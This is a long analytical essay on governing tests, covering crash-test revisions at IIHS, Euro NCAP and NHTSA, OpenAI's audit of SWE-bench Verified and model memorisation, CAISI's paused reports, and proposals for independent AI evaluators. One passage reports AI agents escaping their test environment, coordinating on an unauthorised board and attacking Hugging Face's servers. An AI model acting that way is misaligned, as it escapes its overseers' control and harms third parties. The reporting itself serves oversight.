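For the updated test, IIHS kept the original speed, barrier and overlap and added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) gives the first results, for 15 small SUVs that had all earned good ratings in the original test. In the updated test, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. Because the crash hadn't changed, a buyer could tell that the lower ratings came from the back seat.

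IIHS started the new test with a scoring method it knew was imperfect. A sensor inside the rear dummy measures how far the seat belt compresses its chest, but it can miss some of the force if the belt crosses higher up. For the first year, IIHS rated a car marginal at best for chest injury if the belt was more than 110 millimetres above the sensor. In February 2024 it switched to a formula that corrects the reading for the belt's position. By then it had rated nearly 90 vehicles, and IIHS's *Changes to the updated moderate overlap front crash test* (2024) lists 13 whose overall rating changed. Five went up and eight went down, including the Toyota RAV4, from acceptable to marginal.

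IIHS had told carmakers about the new formula before the launch, and argued that waiting for the formula would have delayed improvements by a year. It also made unplanned changes, such as raising the height limit to 120 millimetres. Carmakers knew that the first ratings were provisional, but a family that bought a RAV4 in 2023 because of its acceptable rating may not have known. IIHS could have marked the ratings as provisional from the start. It later added a note to its 2022 announcement saying that the criteria and the RAV4's rating had changed.

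IIHS also phased the updated test into its awards over three years, as FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* and IIHS (2026) describe.

| Award year | Needed for Top Safety Pick | Needed for Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Good in the original test | Acceptable or good in the updated test |
| 2025 | Acceptable or good in the updated test | Good in the updated test |
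| 2026 | Good in the updated test | Good in the updated test |

By March 2026, 63 vehicles had won an award, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier, even though the rules were stricter. The count depends partly on how many models IIHS had tested by then, but some carmakers clearly responded to the stricter rules. Hyundai changed the rear belt buckles of its Palisade, and IIHS gives its top award only to Palisades built after November 2025. No minivan had won an award by March.

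### Euro NCAP's three-year cycle

Euro NCAP's members revise its tests together on a published schedule, now every three years. The 2026 protocols are the largest revision since the programme introduced its overall star rating in 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025). A car gets a percentage score in each of four "stages of safety": safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The star rating depends on minimum scores in every stage, so a car can't make up for weak crash protection with excellent driver monitoring.

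Several changes respond to drivers' complaints. They found some driver assistance systems annoying or intrusive, so Euro NCAP now also assesses these systems on real roads and gives credit for smooth steering corrections. It also considers whether common controls have physical buttons. Other changes concern people the old tests covered less well. Frontal crash tests will represent a wider range of ages and body sizes, partly through computer simulation. Electric door handles must still work after a crash so that rescuers can get in. Euro NCAP doesn't explain in its announcement how its members settle disagreements, so an outsider can't tell whose objections shaped the final rules.

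Euro NCAP published its 2026 protocols the year before they took effect (CTIF, *Euro NCAP has published the new 2026 Safety Rating Protocols for vehicles*, 2025). This gave carmakers time to prepare, but also to get cars rated under the old rules. Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* reports a record number of assessments that year and gives the coming rules as one reason. A buyer who compares a five-star car from 2025 with one from 2026 may therefore be comparing results from two different tests.

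Carmakers can meet the new standard. The first two cars assessed under it, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The standard will also stay the same for a while. Smy reports in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* that the Australasian programme, which developed its protocols with Euro NCAP, has fixed them for three years. Carmakers can plan around stable rules, but a weakness discovered just after a revision may not be corrected until the next one.

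### NHTSA's public consultation

NHTSA publishes a proposal, asks for comments and then announces a decision. This is the most open and the slowest of the three procedures. The agency's last major upgrade applied to model year 2011. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2015) listed a pedestrian protection test among its planned upgrades, but the formal proposal came more than seven years later.

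One part of the latest update to NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program was the pedestrian test. The other added four driver assistance technologies, such as automatic braking for pedestrians, and tightened the existing requirements for automatic braking. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2022) opened the consultation on driver assistance, and NHTSA reports the later decisions and the delay.

| Step | Driver assistance | Pedestrian protection |
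|---|---|---|
| Request for comments | 9 March 2022 | 26 May 2023 |
| Final decision | 3 December 2024 | 25 November 2024 |
| Planned start | Model year 2026 | Model year 2026 |
| Carmakers' request for a delay | 25 April 2025 | 25 April 2025 |
| Notice of delay | 22 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| Revised start | Model year 2027, with early credit for 2026 models | Model year 2027 |

NHTSA released its first pedestrian test results on 18 September 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed. It doesn't give the number that failed or the number that manufacturers hadn't submitted, so the share that passed is unknown. The results came nearly 11 years after the 2015 notice, and the delay that carmakers requested accounts for only one of those years.

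In May 2026 NHTSA proposed adding automatic braking for reversing cars, then extended the comment period by 30 days because the carmakers' alliance had asked for more time (NHTSA, 2026). In August it proposed delaying its updated overall ratings by two years, PolicyRisk reports.

### Notice and delay

Carmakers had less than a year between NHTSA's final decisions and the planned start. They would have to redesign cars, buy test equipment and upgrade their laboratories. They warned that only a few models could qualify at first, leaving buyers with little to compare. Their strongest point was that the pedestrian test had no published procedure, since an engineer can't reliably design a bonnet to pass an unpublished test. The agency released the procedure only when it announced the delay. It also needed the extra time to try out the tests on 2025 cars, correct any errors and build databases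 for the results.

But NHTSA rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass a new test when it begins. Its ratings are meant to show buyers which cars do better than the law requires. When it began recommending forward collision warning in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria. That share had reached 92% by 2023. Waiting until most cars could pass would have removed much of the incentive to improve them.

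Safety and consumer groups argue that delaying a revision keeps bad information in use and leaves people unprotected. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the star rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars, and points out that Congress had ordered the update. While the update is delayed, carmakers benefit from the old ratings and pedestrians are less safe.

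A similar argument arose in November 2026 over a legal requirement for better automatic brakes. NHTSA proposed giving carmakers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than planned. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. IIHS's results seem to support the campaigners, because more than 77% of the 2026 models it had tested by March were good or acceptable at avoiding other vehicles. However, IIHS tests at up to 43 mph, while the legal requirement covers speeds of up to 90 mph, so carmakers could do well in IIHS's tests and still be far from meeting the requirement.

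Vendors can reasonably ask to see the procedure before a test starts, but not to delay the test until most of their products can pass. NHTSA found a sensible compromise for driver assistance. A 2026 car that passed the new braking test got credit for both the new test and the old ones it replaced, and a car that passed only the old ones kept its credit for another year. The agency gave no early credit for pedestrian protection because carmakers couldn't yet know exactly what the test would require.

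### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

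OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the automated tests required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked. One test required a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description had left out. For example, one problem came from a code change that had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them. The remaining seven had other faults.

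The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, which includes 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit. Some of those may have the opposite fault of accepting wrong solutions because their tests are too lenient. An audit of failures is unlikely to find such problems.

If the 82 problems were truly impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest honest score would be

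418 / 500 = 83.6%

But the top score that Vals AI reported in September 2026 was 97.0%, or 485 problems out of 500. If Vals AI used the full set with the original tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the faulty problems. It may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing what the hidden tests required. OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the problems may have been very hard rather than impossible. Whichever explanations apply, the last 13 points of that score are weak evidence of how well the model would fix a customer's software.

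OpenAI had already seen signs of memorization in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them cited the later software version that had introduced a setting the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for.

The company then used GPT-5 to test how much of each problem GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. GPT-5 had the real solution and up to 15 turns to prompt each model, and a second AI model checked that its prompts hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

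This shows that the models were trained on some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of problems each model had memorized. The models may not have learned from the benchmark itself. The problems come from popular public software, so a company could easily train on the fixes without downloading the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement until it had built its own new tests. The same questioning revealed some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. For the longer term, the company favours problems that experts write privately, with trained reviewers grading the answers. This approach costs more and makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

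### When a vendor declares a test dead

OpenAI didn't create the original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, and it competes with the other companies that report scores on the test. A company in that position could call a test broken because a rival was winning, then recommend one on which its own models did better. OpenAI also chose which problems to audit by looking at where its own model failed. It had helped make SWE-bench Verified and promoted it for a year and a half, so it had benefited from the test while the scores were useful to it.

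There is little sign that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, though. It published evidence against its own model as well as its competitors', and the problems are public, so anyone can look up the missing function name. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's audit involved at least 828 individual reviews, which few academic teams could afford. An owner that refused evidence from vendors would miss many faults, because vendors study their models' failures more closely than anyone else.

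Nobody clearly had the job of deciding what to do with the evidence. OpenAI could stop reporting its own scores, but it couldn't retire the test, and others were still publishing results on it seven months later. The owner could instead have repaired or removed the 82 problems and released a new version, as Epoch did with FrontierMath. That would have fixed the faulty tests but not the contamination. Carmakers also report faults in crash tests and ask for changes, but NHTSA or IIHS decides, and a carmaker that disagrees can't declare the test retired.

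### Revision rules for an AI suite

Most revision rules for an AI evaluation suite could come from crash testing, with some changes because models improve faster than cars and can memorise questions.

Every score should carry a version number. A small change, such as from 2.0 to 2.1, could mean that the owner corrected some items, while a change to 3.0 would mean that it changed what the test measures or how it weighs errors. Changes to the software that runs the test need a number too. Epoch AI, for example, tells readers that in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, so they know to be careful with older scores.

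The owner should also keep every model's full answers. IIHS already had the measurements from its earlier tests, so it could apply its new formula to the nearly 90 vehicles it had rated, with no new crash tests. An AI evaluator that finds a mistake in its grading can also regrade stored answers at little cost, and has to run the models again only if it changes the questions.

The owner should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose an older model scores 92% on version 1 and 55% on version 2, and its successor scores 70% on version 2. The successor has improved by 15 points, but it would look worse if the older model had been tested only on version 1. If the two versions rank current models differently, the owner should explain why before retiring the old version.

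The overlap can't last as long as it does in crash testing. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and the best model solved 80.9% eighteen months later, so a three-year cycle like Euro NCAP's could leave a test out of date for much of its life. A few months would probably be enough, since the evaluator only has to rerun the models, while a carmaker has to build a new car.

Vendors still need advance notice of the rules, but not of the questions. The owner could announce the skills it will test, the format, the scoring rule, the starting date and a few sample items. It should then test all the leading models within a few days of each other. Otherwise, a vendor whose model went first could use any questions it had seen to prepare its next model before the owner had tested its rivals' models.

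Deciding in advance what will trigger a revision also helps. The owner might commit to revising the test when three vendors score above 95%, or when a yearly audit of randomly chosen items finds faults in more than 5% of them. The exact thresholds matter less than setting them early, because an owner that is free to choose when to revise can change the test whenever a favoured company falls behind.

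The suite needs a named body to decide when to revise or retire a test. Vendors, users and people affected by the product could all send it evidence of faults, but vendors shouldn't vote on retiring a test they compete on. The body would publish its reasons and decide within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, so that requests for more time couldn't postpone the decision indefinitely. Until it decided, the current version of the test would stay in use, with a note beside the scores describing the suspected fault.

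## Paying for the evaluator and protecting its right to publish

A body that audits tests and decides when to retire them needs money every year, and its funders can pressure it without changing any scores. They can pay for some tests and not others, or cut the budget after an unwelcome report. The evaluator also has to be free to publish. A government or a company can take that freedom away fairly easily, because testing can continue as before and the only visible change is that the reports stop.

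### Who pays the older evaluators

Car insurers provide all of IIHS's funding. They pay when people get hurt in crashes, so on the whole they want what motorists want. They also insure every make of car, so they have no reason to favour one manufacturer. Their influence is easier to see in what IIHS chooses to test. For some years it crashed cars at low speed and published the repair costs, which mattered more to insurers than to people concerned with road deaths.

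Euro NCAP's members sponsor tests of particular cars, and carmakers can also pay to have their own models assessed. A carmaker that expects five stars has more reason to volunteer than one that expects two, so carmakers' money probably affects which cars get a rating, and how soon, more than it affects the rating itself. The members' money matters because it can pay for tests that carmakers would rather avoid.

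The FDA gets nearly half its budget from the industries it regulates. Congress introduced drug application fees in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, and in return the FDA promised to meet deadlines. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year.

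The fees did speed up approvals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.1% later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference, about one drug in 250, could easily be chance. The auditors also found that work outside drug reviews had received a smaller share of the FDA's resources since the fees began.

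The deadlines may have done more harm than the money. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though FDA researchers disputed their data.

NIST charges vendors nothing to enter its face recognition tests. Congress pays for most of NIST's work, and agencies that use face recognition, such as the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, have helped pay for these tests. Most of the test photographs also come from government files, so NIST knows much more about matching mugshots and visa pictures than about matching images from shop cameras like those that caused trouble at Rite Aid.

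In all four cases, funding seems to have affected speed and priorities more than results. But none of these funders had much to gain from hiding a particular result. A government that pays for an evaluator can also give it orders.

### How CAISSI stopped publishing

CAISI is part of NIST but has not kept the same freedom to publish. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then also became acting director.

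Testing continued through these changes. The unit said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes renegotiated agreements with the three companies, which let the unit test their models in classified environments before release.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before any other outsider. A classified benchmarking process would set the threshold for counting a model as powerful. The following week the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the unit to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs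 AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials.

The reported reason was national security. Officials increasingly feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason to withhold some details, because a report that named the model best at breaking into computers and described the prompts that got past its safeguards would help an attacker. It is a weaker reason to publish nothing. NIST keeps its photographs secret and still publishes error rates, and CAISI could similarly have reported which models it tested and how they compared, while leaving out the methods.

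Some officials disagreed with the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had only a week earlier called for strengthening the unit.

Days later, on 12 June, another part of the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Because CAISSI's reports were on hold, outsiders had little government information with which to judge either decision.

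In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but didn't say how the government would check compliance. After six leading developers had joined the pact, he set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and one of the force's four leaders, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

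By 8 November CAISSI still had no permanent leader, and its allocation was $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working at CAISSI. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that it has altered a finding, but without published reports, outsiders could not tell if it had. The informality is also a problem, because a request to keep somebody informed may leave no record, whereas Congress can question a formal transfer of authority and a court can review it.

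Others argue that being closer to the president could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money, which it certainly needs. Influence matters too, because an evaluator is not much use if decision-makers ignore it. But staff have a reason to avoid embarrassing the White House if their budget depends on its goodwill, and even a well-funded evaluator can't help a hospital or a school choose a model if it doesn't publish its findings.

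### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The rules of the new testing framework are also secret. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it. The official said the rules were unclassified, but that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the directive to Anthropic. CAISSI is not among them. Protect Democracy is seeking the procedure, the terms on which companies take part, and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get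 early access to a model. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The complaint mainly argues that only some companies have seen the rules. A company left out of early access can't know why, and Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't read. A safety researcher can't tell whether the government tests for a danger that has already appeared. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before for refusing some uses of their technology, so the public shouldn't just trust it to be fair. Secret criteria would make favouritism hard to detect, even if the tests were sound.

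In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

- A seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
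- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government says covers the legal authority for the framework.
- Twenty-eight emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government argued that disclosing the records could gravely damage national security. It also cited a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality, and the privacy of legal advice and presidential discussions. Some of these grounds are plausible, since the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a foreign government might want to know which businesses had a powerful hacking tool.

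The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified, and in August the government's own official described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was wrong or somebody classified it later. The government could also black out sensitive passages and release the rest, but it says no part of the 60 pages can be released separately. By early November, no court appeared to have ruled on these claims.

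A win for Protect Democracy would reveal how the government tests models, and perhaps who gets them early, but it wouldn't require CAISI to publish any results.

### Private evaluators and their ties

Private evaluators can publish without asking the White House, but they usually need something from the companies they examine. For example, OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate after AI agents it was testing escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The investigators used about 1,300 transcripts to work out how some 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and how roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They published their analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

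That is a much fuller public account than the government has given of its own testing. But the investigators could write it only because OpenAI let them see the transcripts. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), they also used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and ran the analysis on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for 25 investigations at that price, with nothing left for salaries.

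METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies. That can be true if free credits don't count as funding. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't be spent on wages, but an organisation that expects to need more credits and another invitation still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Nothing in the published account suggests that METR went easy on OpenAI. The greater risk is that a company can choose which incidents it invites anyone to investigate.

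In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics attacked some evaluators in September, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just moved to METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading companies are well placed to judge what a model can do.

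An evaluator who believes that AI may be catastrophic might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends or family at the company might play it down. Neither the belief nor the relationship proves that a particular finding is wrong, and excluding everyone who has either might leave few people able to do the work. The reply about timing isn't fully reassuring, because a person may know about a possible appointment before it happens. A better safeguard would be for evaluators to declare such ties before the work begins and for a second team with different ties to check the main findings.

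Even an evaluator funded by philanthropy rather than by the vendor may have reasons to choose some tests over others. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports evaluations but points out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the groups that lobby for laws requiring evaluations. Opponents can then portray the lobbying as a way of creating work for the donors' other grantees. Leicht also thinks the incentives favour alarming results. A finding that a model could do something frightening gets press coverage, and it can even help the vendor by making the model sound capable. Careful estimates of how often the model would misbehave get less attention.

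Leicht would separate the two jobs, with evaluators selling a technical service and others, such as government institutes, deciding when to use it. That answers the complaint about lobbying, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on whoever hires it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also list subtler pressures, such as an evaluator owning shares in an AI company or hoping to work there.

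Auditors see a danger in competition. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that firms which do the work properly need protection from others that undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the White House pact's provisions on independent assessments, and asks who will audit the auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits and would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out. Their concern is still plausible, because if companies can choose their evaluators, a strict one loses customers even without bribery.

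Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, so they would be unlikely to go easy on each other. But exaggeration would be a problem, and few companies would want to show an unreleased model to a competitor.

### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026, two researchers at the Federation of American Scientists proposed taking the choice away from the company. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh, also spoke to the Associated Press about CAISSI and argued for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) asks Congress to create a federal body with three main jobs.

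The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors who met minimum standards. It would collect fees from AI companies that opted in and use them to support the auditors, including new firms. When a model needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the auditor. The proposal compares this with the accounting rules for public companies, where an independent board supervised by the government accredits the auditors. The proposal goes further in one respect, because a public company still picks its own auditor from the approved firms.

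The researchers chose private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The researchers reason that if the White House can direct an agency's experts, it may be safer for those experts to work elsewhere.

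### The pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie had proposed a private version a year earlier, in which AI companies would pay into a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Their inspiration came from Germany, where more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association grew into the TÜV organisations that now test cars and medical devices.

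Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that comes to

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

Even the smallest contribution in that range would almost match CAISSI's yearly allocation. Koivula and Tlaie note that large American companies pay similar sums for financial audits, which makes it hard for an AI company to call them excessive.

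The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could provide the initial funding, but an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set entry standards for evaluators and reassign them to a different company after a fixed period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

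### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Both proposals would stop a company from choosing its own evaluator, and an experiment in India suggests that this can make a large difference. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors reported only 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also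 simpler than judging an AI model, and the results are easier to check.

An invented example shows what each part of the proposals might add. Suppose five evaluators can examine a dangerous model. Four would each wrongly pass it 10% of the time, and the fifth would do so 60% of the time.

| How the company gets its evaluator | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| It chooses the most lenient one | 60% |
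| The assigning body draws one of the five at random | 20% |
| The body first removes the lenient one, then draws | 10% |
| The body draws from all five, but the company may try up to three times and report only a pass | 49% |

The last row assumes a new draw each time, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³. Random assignment loses most of its value if the company can keep failures private, which is the same problem as with Chatbot Arena. The assigning body would have to record every audit when it begins, as a clinical trial register does, and publish both passes and failures.

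Assigning evaluators to companies should also improve the evaluators over time, because lenient ones would no longer get extra business. But it can't force a company to take part. A company that expected a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse, whose fee is opt-in, or out of a voluntary fund. Big customers could require an assigned audit in their contracts, as many buyers of face recognition require a NIST evaluation. California's legislature has passed a bill that would have the state certify independent evaluators by 2028, but certification alone wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient certified evaluator.

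If accreditation standards cover only what current evaluators know how to measure, all accredited evaluators may miss the same problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and do more to protect AI companies. After an accident, a company could point to its accredited audit even if the audit was never designed to prevent that accident.

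### Political control of the assigning body

The clearinghouse is more exposed here, because it would be a federal body. A White House that wanted to protect a favoured company could influence which evaluators were on the list, without interfering with the draw. In the example, removing two of the four strict evaluators would raise the dangerous model's chance of passing from 20% to about 27%, and removing all four would raise it to 60%. Officials could justify the removals by citing evaluators' links with effective altruism or with AI companies, and some of the public would agree.

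Using private auditors therefore solves only part of the problem the researchers identified. The experts would no longer work for the president, but their accreditation and next assignment could still depend on people who did. Congress could limit that influence by giving the clearinghouse's leaders fixed terms, writing the grounds for removing an auditor into law, and requiring a public reason for any removal, which the auditor could challenge in court. If *Slaughter* makes fixed terms weak protection, auditors would have to rely mainly on the written grounds and the right to challenge their removal.

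A private fund would be harder for the White House to command, but its contributors could put pressure on it. If one company pays $50 million and four others pay $10 million each, the largest contributor provides 56% of the money and could influence the choice of evaluators by hinting that it might leave, without breaking any rule. Companies could reduce this risk by committing money several years ahead. The fund might also end up close to the industry's own standards body that Clayton may allow, especially if the Frontier Model Forum started it.

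The fund would also face some political pressure. Its contributors want the government's goodwill, particularly while secret rules govern the early release of their models. An official who disliked an evaluator could complain to the companies instead of to the fund.

In the long run, Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge AI companies lower premiums if they pass credible assessments. That would bring AI evaluation closer to the IIHS arrangement, in which those who pay for the tests lose money when the product hurts someone. They concede that AI harms are harder to insure against, because one failure could cause losses around the world at once. Insurers would also need laws that made AI companies liable for the damage. Until then, few of those who can pay for an evaluator have a financial reason to want it to find failures.

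Changing who pays does not by itself protect publication under either scheme. A company can demand a veto over the report before it grants access, and a government can classify the results. To prevent this, the contract could fix a publication date before the test begins. Anyone who wanted a passage withheld would have to identify it and give a reason, and the published report would show that something was missing. If the evaluator found a flaw that attackers could use, it might delay publishing the details for 90 days, as security researchers often do while a company repairs its software. Under such a rule, the White House could still have kept dangerous methods out of CAISSI's reports, but it would have had to object to them one at a time.

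## Dividing control of an AI evaluation suite

A well-funded evaluator that is free to publish still needs a definition of failure, and it may not be the right body to write one. Vendors, users, governments, independent testers and standards bodies can each make a case for holding some of the six ownership powers, but none has a good case for holding them all.

### The case for each owner

Vendors know their models best and can act on a bad result at once. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An outside evaluator might have found the same faults, but it couldn't have cancelled the release.

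This is good evidence that a vendor's own tests can matter, but weak evidence that they are enough. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so it could have lowered the standard without anyone outside noticing. Some vendors also try to stop their customers from testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI startup that offered a law school a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute, which suggests buyers may have more bargaining power than they use.

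Users know what they need a product to do. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

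But most users, unlike Epoch, don't specialize in testing models. Ho and colleagues cite a leading law firm that spent more than a year trying out an AI legal assistant, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it saved time or money. American federal agencies have less choice, because White House budget office guidance tells them to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and to avoid contracts that would prevent this. Even a diligent user may ignore harm to other people, as Rite Aid did with the shoppers its cameras misidentified.

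Governments can compel vendors to take part, and they hold secrets that some tests need. A test of whether a model could help someone build an advanced biological weapon may draw on classified research that a private evaluator can't see. But government testing is expensive, and a government can silence its own testers, as happened at CAISI. If the government is the only tester, one budget cut could end all testing.

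Independent bodies don't sell the product, but they usually need the vendor's permission to examine it closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies grant this access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Standards bodies bring the parties together to agree on a method. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, has rules for balanced representation, voting and handling opposing views. This process is slow, and NIST is trying to speed it up by writing "zero drafts" on AI testing and documentation for standards bodies, which will probably change them. In the 1980s, small groups of companies in some industries began setting standards among themselves. This was faster because, according to Abdu and Jacobs, they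 left out everyone with different interests.

### Criteria for choosing a developer

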